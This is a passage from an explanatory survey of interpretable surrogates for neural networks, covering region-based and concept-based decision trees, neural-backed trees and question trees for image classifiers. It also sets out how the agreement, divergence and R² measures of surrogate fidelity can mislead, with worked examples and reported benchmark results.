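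This is largest at $t = -0.5$, and by symmetry there is an equal peak at 0.5. GLEAMS would therefore split halfway along one arm of the V instead of at the bend. MOB uses its test only to choose the feature and then searches for the threshold with the lowest error, so it would split at 0. GLEAMS can correct this with further splits, but they add regions. The misplaced splits may partly explain why its average $R^2$ was 1 on an artificial model with jumps and 0.98 on one with bends. Many neural networks compute functions that bend without jumping.

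GLEAMS stops splitting a region when the formula's $R^2$ exceeds 0.95 or when too few points remain. The minimum is 20 or one more than the number of features, whichever is smaller. A linear formula can pass through every point when there are only as many points as coefficients, so a perfect fit in a tiny region isn't evidence that the formula describes the model between those points.

Visani and colleagues tested GLEAMS on XGBoost and on a neural network with two hidden layers, using three tabular data sets: wine quality, house prices and the severity of Parkinson's disease. They compared it with LIME, with SHAP (which divides a prediction among the features using Shapley values) and with partial dependence plots, or PDP, which show how the average prediction changes with one feature. "Local ranking" is the rank correlation between a method's feature importances and the effect of changing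 each feature within the input's GLEAMS region. For "recall", they trained models on only some of the features and counted how many of these each method ranked at the top. The results for the neural network were:

| Data | Measure | LIME | SHAP | PDP | GLEAMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | local ranking | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Wine | recall | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Houses | local ranking | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.83 | −0.19 |
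| Houses | recall | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Parkinson's | local ranking | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Parkinson's | recall | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

GLEAMS did well on the wine data, but its local rankings were useless on the other two datasets, even though the test used GLEAMS's own regions. Visani and colleagues attribute the poor rankings to those datasets' larger number of features, which makes the network's surface more complicated, and expect more sample points to help. They give the number of points as 15, which is probably an exponent ($2^{15}$ is 32,768), because the algorithm's rules would not allow even one split with 15 points.

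To rank features globally, GLEAMS averages the size of each feature's coefficient over all the regions, weighting each region by its volume because the points are spread evenly. A large region that contains no real inputs therefore counts for more than a small one that contains most of them. The method also assumes that every feature is continuous.

### Regions of any shape on a map

All these trees produce regions with straight edges parallel to the axes, which fit poorly when a model's behaviour follows an irregular boundary such as a coastline. Shikuri and Fujisawa (2025), in *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction*, don't use a tree and let regions take any shape, as long as each is in a single piece. Their example is an insurance company that may have a risk estimate for every address but wants to manage only a handful of districts.

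One partition method links each location to its neighbours and looks for the division into $m$ connected regions in which predictions vary least around each region's average. An exact search is impractical with 100,000 locations, so the method merges them into 30 small groups with similar predictions and uses an optimisation program to assign whole groups to regions. The resulting division is provably worse than the best one by at most twice the distance between the original predictions and the group averages. This guarantee is loose in practice, and even a tighter version allowed a gap of 20 to 32 points on the scale of the table below.

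The teacher was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that interpolates between measured values. Two targets came from Californian housing data and two from estimates of losses from natural hazards in the south-eastern United States. The table shows the error with four regions as a percentage of the error with no division. The greedy method repeatedly merges the two neighbouring groups that are most similar.

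| Target | Optimised decision tree | Greedy merging | Optimised connected regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| House price | 76.2 | 59.7 | 57.2 |
| Income | 75.9 | 67.1 | 64.0 |
| Building losses | 60.3 | 45.8 | 42.9 |
| Agricultural losses | 77.1 | 66.0 | 64.0 |

These errors are distances, so squaring them gives the share of variation that the regions fail to capture. For building losses, that share was about 36% with the tree and 18% with connected regions. Greedy merging provided most of the improvement, so with four regions, allowing freer shapes mattered more than optimising them. With two regions, optimisation could matter a great deal. For building losses, the error was 58.6 with optimised regions, compared with 77.5 with greedy merging and 79.0 with the tree.

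When regions can take any shape, two distant areas with similar predictions can count as one region if a thin chain of unlike locations joins them. Assigning whole groups of locations to regions prevents these chains but makes the borders coarse. *Interpretable Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (Shikuri, 2026) allows a group on the border to belong to two regions, as long as both regions would stay connected without it. On the same four targets, this lowered the error by 0.1 to 0.8 points compared with whole groups, so the coarse borders had added little error.

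A reader can understand an irregular region when it appears on a map. A leaf of a tree can be described in words, such as "income above 50,000 and age below 30", but an irregular region in a space of twenty features has neither a picture nor a short description.

### Regions from a network's hidden units

Of the methods described so far, only GIRP was used to explain deep classifiers. The published tests of GLEAMS included a small neural network, but the tasks were all tabular regression. The spatial studies and the comparison of the four tree algorithms also used regression, without any neural network. *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) combines regions with soft labels for deep image classifiers.

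The method relies on a property of ReLU networks, whose hidden units output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. For all inputs that activate the same units, the network's logits are an exact linear function of the input. The network therefore already divides its inputs into linear regions, but a deep network can have so many regions that almost every input falls in a different one.

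REALM reduces the number of regions in two steps. It distils the deep network into a student with a single wide hidden layer, using Hinton and colleagues' combination of soft and true labels. It then records which of the student's hidden units each input switches on, and clusters these on-off patterns into a chosen number of regions. Each region gets its own linear classifier. A separate linear model, the gate, learns to predict an input's region from its features, so a reader can see why the input belongs there.

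On MNIST, the result was nearly as accurate as the teacher, and the regions separated different ways of writing the same digit. The gate recovered the regions almost perfectly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On Flowers, the hardest of the three image sets for the gate, its area under the ROC curve was 0.974 out of 1. The gate did less well on Californian house prices, where the method used 150 regions. More regions can also make an input's assignment less stable. In an idealised analysis by Cheng and colleagues, going from 5 regions to 150 nearly doubles the margin by which an input must belong to its region before the stability guarantee applies.

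REALM uses the deep network's soft labels to shape its regions, but the linear classifiers inside them learn from the true labels. They therefore tend to correct the network's mistakes, which makes REALM less suitable as a surrogate. On Flowers, even the shallow student differed from its teacher by ranking the classes better.

For images, the linear models use features that the student learned during distillation, not pixels. On MNIST, a high value of feature "g_613" is a strong reason for placing a digit in one region instead of two others. This feature is a single position in one of the student's internal feature maps. The coefficient is exact, but a reader learns little from it without knowing what that position responds to.

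## What can a tree split on when the inputs are photographs?

A tree is readable only if people can understand the questions it splits on. "Is the patient over 60?" is clear by itself, and even a single pixel can be meaningful in MNIST, where every digit is centred and about the same size. In ordinary photographs, a single pixel means little because objects can appear anywhere and at any size. Suppose a dog's eye covers 10 by 10 pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph. If the eye is equally likely to be anywhere, a given pixel falls inside it in about 0.2% of photographs, or one in 500. In the rest, the same pixel shows something else, such as grass, sky or carpet.

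A filter over the whole image, like those in Frosst and Hinton's soft trees, has a similar problem. Let $w(p)$ be the filter's weight at pixel $p$ and $o(p)$ the object's brightness there. Shift the object to each of the $N$ possible positions in turn, letting whatever leaves one edge return at the opposite one. The filter's average response is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_s \sum_p w(p)\,o(p-s) = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_p w(p)\Big)\Big(\sum_p o(p)\Big)$$

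The right-hand side depends on the object only through its total brightness, so a dog and a cat of equal total brightness produce the same average response, whatever the weights are.

Convolutional networks slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of its responses at every position, and later layers combine these maps into features that depend much less on where the object is than pixel values do. Trees for photographs therefore usually split on something the network has computed. But even with these features, a conventional tree is less accurate than the network. *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) reports 64.45% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a tree grown by a standard splitting rule on a network's features, compared with 75.92% for the network itself, a ResNet18. To understand the tree's splits, a reader would also need to know what each feature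 means.

### Trees over object parts

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, built trees that describe predictions in terms of parts such as heads and tails. An ordinary filter often responds to a mixture of parts and textures, so they first modified the network's last convolutional layer, added another, and trained the filters there with an extra loss that encourages each one to respond to a single part. For a 14 by 14 feature map, the loss favours 197 patterns: a single peak at any of the 196 positions, or no response when the part is missing. A filter that responds all over the image, as it might to fur or grass, gets a high loss. They then fine-tuned the network to distinguish one kind of animal from random images.

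The layers after the feature maps consist of linear steps and ReLU units, so for any one photograph the network's score is a linear function of the maps. Zhang and colleagues simplify this to one number per filter:

$$y \approx g \cdot x + b$$

Here $x$ holds the strength of each filter's response, and $g$ holds the filters' weights, which come from the gradient of the score and differ from photograph to photograph. A filter's contribution to the score is its weight times the strength of its response.

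The algorithm builds the tree from the bottom up. Every training photograph of the animal starts as a leaf with its own weights, and the algorithm repeatedly merges two of the nodes directly below the root, each time choosing the pair that best balances fewer nodes against the ability to tell the animal from other images. The new node's weights follow the average direction of its photographs' weights, with filters that matter little switched off.

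These invented weights show what a merger does:

| Photograph | Head filter | Feet filter | Wing filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, standing bird | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| B, standing bird | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 |
| C, flying bird | 0.28 | 0 | 0.96 |

Merging A and B gives a "standing bird" node with weights of 0.71 for the head, 0.71 for the feet and 0 for the wings. If photograph A has a head strength of 2 and a feet strength of 1, the head and feet contribute 1.6 and 0.6 in the network, but 1.41 and 0.71 in the node. The node includes the right parts, but its contribution is too low for the head and too high for the feet.

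To explain a new photograph, the method computes the photograph's own weights from the network and follows the nodes with the most similar weights. The tree cannot do this without the network, and *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018), a survey, notes that it is not designed for classification. Zhang and colleagues did measure its accuracy, to see how much information it had lost. They also measured the overlap between the filters' contributions according to a node and their contributions in the network, dividing the smaller value by the larger. The overlap in the example above is about 0.87. The results for VGG-16, the deepest of their four networks, were:

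| Data | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of nodes below the root | Number of these nodes | Their overlap | Nodes in 100th layer | Their overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILSVRC Animal-Part (30 animals) | 96.7% | 94.4% | 4.8 | 0.23 | 402 | 0.65 |
| PASCAL-Part (6 animals) | 95.4% | 94.2% | 3.8 | 0.22 | 362 | 0.67 |
| CUB200-2011 (birds as one class) | 96.5% | 91.5% | 5.0 | 0.21 | 430 | 0.37 |

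Four or five nodes came within 1 to 5 points of the network's accuracy, but they reproduced its filter contributions poorly. Reaching an overlap of about 0.65 took several hundred nodes for each animal, and on the bird data even 430 nodes were not enough. With AlexNet, an older and smaller network, the few nodes below the root had a higher overlap, 0.37 to 0.47. Accuracy falls as overlap rises, and on the 30 animals it drops to 87.8% at the leaves, where the overlap is 1 by construction. Zhang and colleagues explain that the method finds patterns shared by photographs of the animal without using other images, so finer nodes don't necessarily separate the animal from other images any better.

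The names of the parts are less certain than their contributions. For the bird network, Zhang and colleagues named each filter after the nearest of four landmarks (breast, forehead, nape and tail), so even a filter that detected wings would get one of those names. They checked the contributions by switching off all the filters assigned to a part and measuring the change in the score. For the nodes below the root, the average error was 1.3% of the average score. This check tests how much a group of filters matters, but not whether its name is right. The filter loss is also incompatible with the skip connections in residual networks, which most of the later studies used.

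### Trees over named concepts

Chyung, Tsang and Liu (2019), in *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*, started with concepts that were already named. They took these from BRODEN, a collection of more than 60,000 images labelled with 1,189 concepts such as colours, materials, objects and scenes. About 200 concepts had at least 1,000 examples. For each of these, they passed images with and without the concept through a ResNet-50 and trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart from the activations in one hidden layer. They discarded any linear classifier with an accuracy below 75%.

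Chyung and colleagues then passed new photographs through the same network, recorded which detectors gave a positive output, and used CART to fit a tree that predicts the network's chosen class from these outputs. They had retrained only the network's classification layer, to give it a small task to explain, and kept the features it had learned from ImageNet. Fitting the tree did not change the network.

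On 3,499 photographs of flowers, dogs, cars and people, a tree of depth 5 agreed with the network 91.3% of the time. Much deeper trees agreed only slightly more often. One path classifies a photograph as a car if it shows a wheel, and another classifies it as a person if it shows an eyebrow but no wheel. This test was easy because the four classes are so different. In a second experiment with eight classes, agreement was lower and stopped improving only when trees were more than ten levels deep, which is too deep to read comfortably.

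A detector may also be a poor guide to whether the thing it is named after is present. Suppose a wheel detector just passes the 75% threshold, is equally accurate on images with and without wheels, and a tenth of photographs contain a wheel. It then fires correctly on 7.5% of all photographs and wrongly on 22.5%, so only a quarter of its "wheel" answers are right. In the best layer, the detectors averaged 84.4% accuracy even before Chyung and colleagues discarded the weak ones, but all were trained on BRODEN images and then applied to different photographs. A "wheel" detector that had actually learned to recognise roads could also separate cars from flowers and produce the same tree.

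Even a perfect detector shows only that the layer contains information about wheels, which the network's later layers may not use. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) describes a way to investigate this. A linear detector defines a direction in the layer's activations, and the derivative of the class score along that direction measures how much the prediction would change if the activations moved slightly towards "wheel". One could compute this derivative for every concept in the tree. A value near zero would suggest that the tree splits on a correlation that the network does not use.

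### Concepts that the algorithm finds

Labelled concepts limit the tree to things that somebody has thought of labelling. Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, let an algorithm find the concepts. Their method, TreeICE, collects the last feature maps of a fixed ResNet-50 in a table $A$, with one row for every position in every photograph and one column per feature. It then approximates the table by a product of two smaller ones that contain no negative numbers:

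$$A \approx SD$$

$D$ stores each concept as a fixed combination of features, and $S$ records how strongly each concept is present at each position. Averaging $S$ over all positions in a photograph gives one score per concept. CART then fits a tree that maps these scores to the network's predictions.

The concepts have no names. Each node shows the five photographs that score highest for its concept, with the relevant areas highlighted, and the reader works out what they have in common. In one tree, the path to the Canada warbler began with a concept whose photographs showed yellow bodies. A reader might instead see a yellow breast, or a small bird on a branch, and the method provides no way to choose between these interpretations.

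Mutahar and Miller tested TreeICE on photographs of birds, using groups of 4 to 14 species, 5 to 30 concepts and a maximum tree depth of 10. On average, the tree's prediction matched the network's on 78.7% of photographs, compared with 88.9% for a linear surrogate using the same concepts. The network was 97.75% accurate on these small groups of species.

The linear surrogate has an advantage because a ResNet-50 ends by averaging its feature maps over the image and applying a linear layer. The surrogate reuses that layer's weights, so it loses only what the concepts fail to capture. A tree has to approximate the same linear function with thresholds. With too few concepts, however, the linear surrogate's agreement with the network dropped to 20% or less in the worst cases, while the tree's stayed above 50%, probably because CART fits its splits to the concepts available.

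A linear model can still be harder to read than a tree. *ConceptTree* (2026) compared a tree with a sparse linear classifier built on the same concepts, for decisions by a robot that handles objects. The tree explained individual decisions more concisely, because each one depends only on the concepts along its path. The linear classifier usually needed a fairly large set of concepts, even though many of its weights were zero.

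Mutahar and Miller also describe two related systems. CNN2DT names a network's features by comparing them with labelled images and then fits a tree, but the structure of its trees changed with the number of training examples. ACDTE finds concepts by clustering image segments and fits a shallow tree to images similar to the one it is explaining. *DeepVID* (Wang, Gou and colleagues, 2019) likewise uses distillation to visually explain a single prediction, so it does not summarise the whole network.

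### A tree of classes from the last layer

Wan and colleagues' neural-backed decision trees split on groups of classes instead of parts or concepts. A network's final layer has one weight vector per class. The class's logit is the dot product of that vector and the image's features, so classes with similar vectors tend to get similar logits. The method scales every vector to the same length, then repeatedly joins the two most similar classes or groups until they form a single tree. The tree might separate animals from vehicles at the top and cats from dogs at the bottom.

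Each group's weights are the average of its classes' weights, so its score for a photograph is the average of its classes' logits. A softmax over the scores of a node's branches gives the branch probabilities. As in a soft decision tree, the prediction comes from the leaf with the highest path probability. But here each leaf stands for one class, so its path probability is the probability of that class.

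The table applies this to a tree that first separates cat and dog from car. The first photograph, used earlier to illustrate soft labels, has logits of 6, 3 and 0. The second has logits of 6, −4 and 5.

| Photograph | Method | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | network | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| First | tree | 0.942 | 0.047 | 0.011 |
| Second | network | 0.731 | 0.000 | 0.269 |
| Second | tree | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.982 |

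For the second photograph, the network's highest logit is for cat, but its logit for dog is very low. This pulls the animal average down to 1, well below the 5 for car, so the tree predicts car. The tree is least faithful when the network gives one member of a group a high logit and another a very low one.

The tree's path also depends only on the soft label, because adding the same number to every logit shifts all the averages equally. Two photographs with identical soft labels therefore take the same path, just as they have the same best position on a DarkSight map.

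To make the trees more accurate, Wan and colleagues retrained the network with an additional loss, the cross-entropy between the tree's path probabilities and the true label. These are their results for ResNet18. The last column is for the same kind of tree with a hierarchy from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning.

| Data | Classes | Original network | Tree, network unchanged | Tree after retraining | WordNet hierarchy |
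|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.97% | 94.38% | 94.82% | 94.37% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.92% | 61.93% | 77.09% | 74.08% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 64.13% | 45.51% | 64.23% | 60.26% |

The retrained trees match or beat the original network. On ImageNet, with a different network, the retrained tree reached 76.60%, compared with 77.23% for the original. This is much better than the other trees in this section could do on so many classes, but the column for the unchanged network matters more for explaining an existing network. Wan and colleagues do not report how often the tree and the unchanged network agree, but the difference in accuracy means they must disagree on at least 14% of the CIFAR-100 images and 18.6% of the TinyImageNet ones.

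The retrained tree describes the retrained network. Wan and colleagues trained that network from scratch where possible, using true labels instead of the original network's outputs, so it wasn't trained to repeat the original's mistakes. The WordNet hierarchy, which comes from a dictionary of meanings rather than a network, also came within about half a point of the best tree's accuracy on CIFAR-10. High accuracy after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the hierarchy was already present in the original network.

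A tree of classes also gives each class only one place, which led Hinton and colleagues to doubt that any tree could capture visual similarity. Wan and colleagues argue that a bird looks more like a plane than like a cat because birds and planes both appear against the sky. But the first split in the tree from their more accurate CIFAR-10 network separates all the animals from all the vehicles, and so birds from planes. DarkSight's map of a different network also separated animals from vehicles, but it could still show a bridge between birds and planes.

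### Testing what a node means

Wan and colleagues name each node automatically by finding the most specific WordNet category that covers all the classes below it. For example, a node above cat and dog is named "mammal". They treat this name as a hypothesis, because the classes might have something else in common. WordNet has no category for cylindrical things, such as pencils and wires, or for things seen in water, such as fish and boats. Their CIFAR-100 tree contains many such groups.

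They test nodes on classes that the network has never seen. To check whether a node separates animals from vehicles, for example, they run photographs of elephants through it and count how many take the animal branch. For one CIFAR-10 network, 80% to 95% of such photographs from CIFAR-100 took the expected branch. With a ResNet18 and 71 new classes from TinyImageNet, 74.8% did. For a node that supposedly separated carnivores from hoofed animals, the share was 67.8%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

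Individual failures can reveal more about a tree than its average performance. The tree classified 88% of seashore photographs, which contained no vehicles, as vehicles with a blue background, mostly ships. The "vehicle" branch evidently responds to water as well as vehicles. The tree also classified 90% of teddy bear photographs as animals, most often dogs.

A less accurate network produced a stranger tree, which grouped frog, cat and airplane together. Wan and colleagues think that more accurate networks arrange their classes more sensibly, but they support this with only two trees. An odd group could accurately describe a poor network, or it could result from comparing classes by their weights alone.

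### What each tree leaves unexplained

| What a node uses | Source of its name | Check on the name | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| filters for object parts | a person or the nearest landmark | image regions that activate the filter | modified and retrained |
| named concepts | labelled images | the detector's accuracy on such images | fixed |
| concepts from factorisation | the reader | five example photographs | fixed |
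| groups of classes | WordNet or a person | photographs of unseen classes | fixed, or retrained for higher accuracy |

The class tree stays accurate because it uses all the features in the network's last hidden layer. It therefore doesn't explain the earlier layers, which make up most of the network. A node may reliably separate cats from dogs without showing how those layers turned fur, ears and background into the features it uses. A concept tree's splits describe more of what is in the photograph, but they leave out any information in the last hidden layer that the concepts don't cover.

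Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) describe a similar trade-off outside trees in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*. Methods that extract concepts from a fixed network produce faithful concepts without names, while methods that name concepts usually retrain or alter the network. In their method, a language model proposes concepts for each class, and CLIP, a model that compares images with text, marks where each concept appears in a photograph. These maps replace $S$ in TreeICE's factorisation and stay fixed, so the method learns only $D$, the combinations of features that best reconstruct the network's activations. Akash and colleagues then add and remove concepts to check that they affect the prediction. A useful experiment would be to build a tree with these concepts in place of TreeICE's nameless ones.

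### Image-text models and vision transformers

Recent image-text models can answer questions about a photograph, so a tree can split on a plain-language question such as "Does the animal have antlers?" *Decomposing Visual Classification* (2025) had a language model write such trees and a person correct them. The tree for traffic signs had 65 nodes and a maximum depth of 16.

In *MYOPIA*, Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues (2026) tested trees of this kind on traffic signs, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They used GPT-4o, Qwen-VL Max and a LLaMA 3.2 model with 11 billion parameters, none of which is among the strongest today. In all 12 combinations of model and data, the model was less accurate when it answered the tree's questions than when it was asked for the class directly. The models could often state the facts in the tree but not recognise them in the image.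 On average, their answers about an attribute were 9.5 to 13.8 points more accurate when they were given the class name than when they were given a photograph.

Errors also accumulate along a path, because one wrong answer rules out the correct class for good. If a model answers each question correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it answers all the questions correctly 66% of the time on a path of eight and 44% of the time on a path of sixteen. Wan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities of whole paths, so a confident decision lower down can outweigh an uncertain one at the top. On CIFAR-100 with the unchanged network, this raised accuracy from 57.63% to 61.93%. A question tree could do the same if the model gave a probability for each answer.

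These trees would not be surrogates even if the answers were more accurate. Their questions come from a language model and a human editor, and nobody fitted the trees to the image-text model's direct predictions. The model might recognise a deer by its legs or the forest behind it, even if it answers the question about antlers correctly.

*Language Model as Visual Explainer* (2024) ties its trees more closely to the model. For each class, a language model writes a tree of attributes, and an image generator produces example pictures for every node. The vision model computes features for these pictures and for the training photographs, and the method assigns each photograph to the node with the most similar features. It then prunes the nodes that attract the fewest photographs and adds new ones. The pruning removes attributes that have little to do with how the model represents the class. But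 the method has to assign each photograph to some node, so being nearest to "antlers" does not prove that the model detects antlers or uses them.

The names in such explanations can be visibly wrong. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) summarises each class by the concepts that are most active on average over a sample of its images. For caterpillars in CIFAR-100, the top concepts include "a long, green body", which is reasonable, but also "a long, thin, orange root" and "a lettuce". The last two presumably come from descriptions of vegetables and score highly because they match the shape of the caterpillar or the leaves around it. A tree that split on "lettuce" might separate caterpillars from other insects well even though the label is wrong.

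Changing the photograph is a stronger check than looking for similar features. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) builds logical statements instead of a tree to explain fixed networks, including vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. For each ImageNet prediction, it finds a small set of features that is enough to reproduce the network's answer, and turns each feature into a yes-or-no condition with a class-specific threshold. It then removes regions of the photograph and links a condition to a region only if the removal switches the condition off. Geng and colleagues found that a few features were enough to explain each prediction, but that these did not always include frequently active features, which is a problem for any tree that selects concepts only because they are often present.

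*OCCAM* (2026) applies the same principle to classifiers when only their output scores are available. It proposes concepts for each image in ordinary language, removes them one at a time and records how the class scores change. It then combines these effects over many images into a global structure of concepts and classes. Because the method needs only output scores, it could also test the nodes of an existing tree. For example, if a path uses the presence of a wheel to predict "car", removing the wheels should lower the score for car. However, removing an object leaves a blank or artificial area, and the classifier may respond to that area as well as to the missing object.

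## How closely do the summaries match the network?

Even a tree with clearly named splits describes a network poorly if the two often give different answers. Researchers usually measure how well a surrogate (the map or tree) matches the network by agreement on the top class, the divergence between their predicted probabilities, or the share of the variation in the network's scores that the surrogate reproduces. A surrogate can do well on any of these measures and still miss something important.

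### What each measure misses

Agreement can be high because the network gives one answer for most inputs. In the French bank's card data, 0.07% of transactions were fraudulent. If a network flags one transaction in a thousand, a tree that never predicts fraud agrees with it 99.9% of the time but doesn't explain how the network detects fraud.

A network's errors can vanish into the average in the same way. Let $a$ be the network's accuracy. Let $A_{\text{right}}$ be the surrogate's agreement with the network on inputs that the network classifies correctly, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ its agreement on the rest. Overall agreement is then

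$$A = a\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

If the network is right on 98% of inputs, and the surrogate agrees with it on 99% of those but on only 30% of the inputs the network gets wrong, overall agreement is 97.6%. Someone using the surrogate to find the network's mistakes would still miss most of them.

When there are only two classes, a reader can work out $A_{\text{wrong}}$ from the overall figures, as with TREPAN's promoter tree, because exactly one model is right in each disagreement. If the surrogate's accuracy is $b$, it corrects the network on a share $(1-A-a+b)/2$ of all inputs, so

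$$A_{\text{wrong}} = 1 - \frac{1-A-a+b}{2(1-a)}$$

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained a network to classify film reviews as positive or negative and distilled it into a student of the same design. The student matched the teacher on 86.5% of test reviews. By the formula, it matched on 92% of the reviews the teacher classified correctly but only 65% of those it got wrong. TREPAN's tree for protein-coding DNA matched its network on 92.4% of sequences overall, but on only about 58% of the network's errors.

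The share of a network's errors that a summary reproduces is hard to estimate precisely when the network is very accurate, because it makes few errors. Frosst and Hinton's MNIST network made 79 errors on the test set. If a tree reproduced about half of them, the margin of error on that share would be about plus or minus 11 percentage points.

The KL divergence takes every probability into account, but it can be tiny when the top choices differ and large when they match. Suppose the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. A student that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 picks the other class, but the divergence is only 0.0008. A student that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 picks the same class as the teacher, but the divergence is 1.57. The first student describes the teacher better, because it shows that the teacher gave the two classes almost equal probabilities.

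The divergence from the teacher is also infinite for many ordinary trees, because their leaves can give a class a probability of exactly zero and a softmax never does. For example, if all the training digits at a leaf had the hard label 7, the leaf gives zero probability to all the other classes. Adding a small constant to each of the leaf's probabilities makes the divergence finite, but its value then depends on the constant.

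For a single numerical score, such as one logit, the usual measure is $R^2$. If $f(x_i)$ is the network's score for input $i$, $g(x_i)$ is the surrogate's and $\bar f$ is the network's average score,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(x_i)-\bar f\big)^2}$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than always predicting the average. A surrogate that does worse than that gets a negative value. Large differences between groups of inputs can dominate $R^2$. Suppose a network gives half its inputs scores around 0 and the other half scores around 10, with a standard deviation of 1 in each half. A surrogate that outputs 0 for the first half and 10 for the second has an $R^2$ of 0.96, although it reproduces none of the variation within either half.

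### Bounds from accuracy alone

The original papers on soft trees and logit trees report how accurate each tree was but not how often it agreed with its network. If the tree and the network were scored on the same test set, their accuracies limit how often the two could have agreed.

The network is wrong on a share $1-a$ of the inputs and the tree on a share $1-b$. Both are therefore right on at least $a+b-1$ of them, and they agree wherever both are right. On at least $|a-b|$ of the inputs, the more accurate model is right and the other is wrong, so they disagree there. This gives

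$$a+b-1 \;\le\; A \;\le\; 1-|a-b|$$

| Tree | Data | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Lowest possible agreement | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree, depth 8 | MNIST | 99.21% | 96.76% | 95.97% | 97.55% |
| Logit tree, depth 10 | MNIST | 99.25% | 86.55% | 85.80% | 87.30% |
| Soft tree, depth 9 | Letter | 95.9% | 81.0% | 76.9% | 85.1% |
| Logit tree, depth 10 | Connect-4 | 86.6% | 73.4% | 60.0% | 86.8% |
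| Tree of classes, network unchanged | CIFAR-100 | 75.92% | 61.93% | 37.85% | 86.01% |

The gap between the two bounds is always twice the error rate of the more accurate model. The MNIST ranges are narrow because the networks made few errors. The CIFAR-100 range is too wide to be very useful.

Even a narrow range doesn't determine how many of the network's errors a summary reproduces. The soft tree reproduces none of its network's 79 errors at the lower bound and all of them at the upper bound. In either case, it disagrees with the network on at least 245 of the 10,000 test digits, about three times as many as the network gets wrong.

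Two accurate models will also agree often even if neither has learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues imagine three independently trained networks with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. By the bounds above, the most accurate network agrees with the least accurate one on at most 60% of inputs and with the middle one on at least 70%. This higher agreement doesn't make the middle network a better distillation, because neither of the other two learned from the most accurate one.

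To separate imitation from accuracy, Stanton and colleagues trained control students on the outputs of an unrelated teacher and compared them with the original teacher. The controls often agreed with it nearly as well as the students it had trained. The same control would work for a surrogate tree. One could retrain the network from new random starting values, distil a tree from the retrained version, and measure how often that tree and the original surrogate each agree with the original network. If both agreed equally often, the surrogate's agreement would not be evidence that it had captured anything specific to that network.

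### Why students fall short of their teachers

A small tree may disagree with a network because it is too simple to reproduce the network's predictions. Stanton and colleagues ruled out this explanation by giving many of their students the same design as the teacher, so that the teacher's own parameters would have produced a perfect match. They trained the students only on soft labels.

This worked with a small network. The teacher was a LeNet trained on only 200 MNIST digits, and it was about 85% accurate. The student learned from the teacher's outputs for the 60,000 MNIST training images and many more images from EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test digits.

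The results were much worse for a ResNet-56, a deeper network, on CIFAR-100. Agreement on test images stayed below 80%, even after the researchers added 50,000 artificial images to the distillation data. With few added images, the student was more accurate than its teacher. As more were added, agreement rose and the student's accuracy fell towards the teacher's.

They found similar gaps with film reviews and ImageNet. Some of the teachers in the table are ensembles.

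| Data | Networks in the teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Agreement | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% | 0.124 |
| Film reviews | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% | 0.052 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% | 0.217 |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 0.142 |

The ensembles were easier to imitate than single networks. Stanton and colleagues suggest this is because averaging smooths the scores of unlikely classes. Making the student deeper than the networks in the ensemble raised agreement by at most two or three points, so lack of capacity was not the main problem.

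They then considered whether the students had been trained on the right data. Using an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks as the teacher, they tried many ways of altering the CIFAR-100 training images. Blending pairs of images at a temperature of 4 worked best, with 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for simple crops and mirror images at the same temperature. Random noise and unrelated photographs made the students worse.

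Another test used teachers trained on half of the CIFAR-100 training images. Students that learned from the teacher's outputs on the other half matched the teacher more closely, but were less accurate, than students that reused the teacher's own training images. This supports using fresh inputs for DarkSight and other surrogates. But the best agreement in this test was only about 85%, so the choice of data explained only a small part of the gap.

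Optimisation explained more of the mismatch. Many students did not match their teachers even on the distillation data, so they could not match them everywhere. When the training images included rotations, vertical flips or changes of colour, agreement on those images was between 80% and 90%. With all three alterations together, it fell to 60% for a student of a single network. More varied images provide more information about the teacher, but they also make the student harder to fit.

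Stanton and colleagues studied this problem in a smaller network, a ResNet-20. The student agreed with its teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. They then started students from a mixture of random parameters and the teacher's final parameters. Training settled on a poor solution when the teacher's share was a quarter or less, but agreement rose to almost 100% when it was 37.5%. This shows that a good solution existed, but gradient descent did not find it from a random start.

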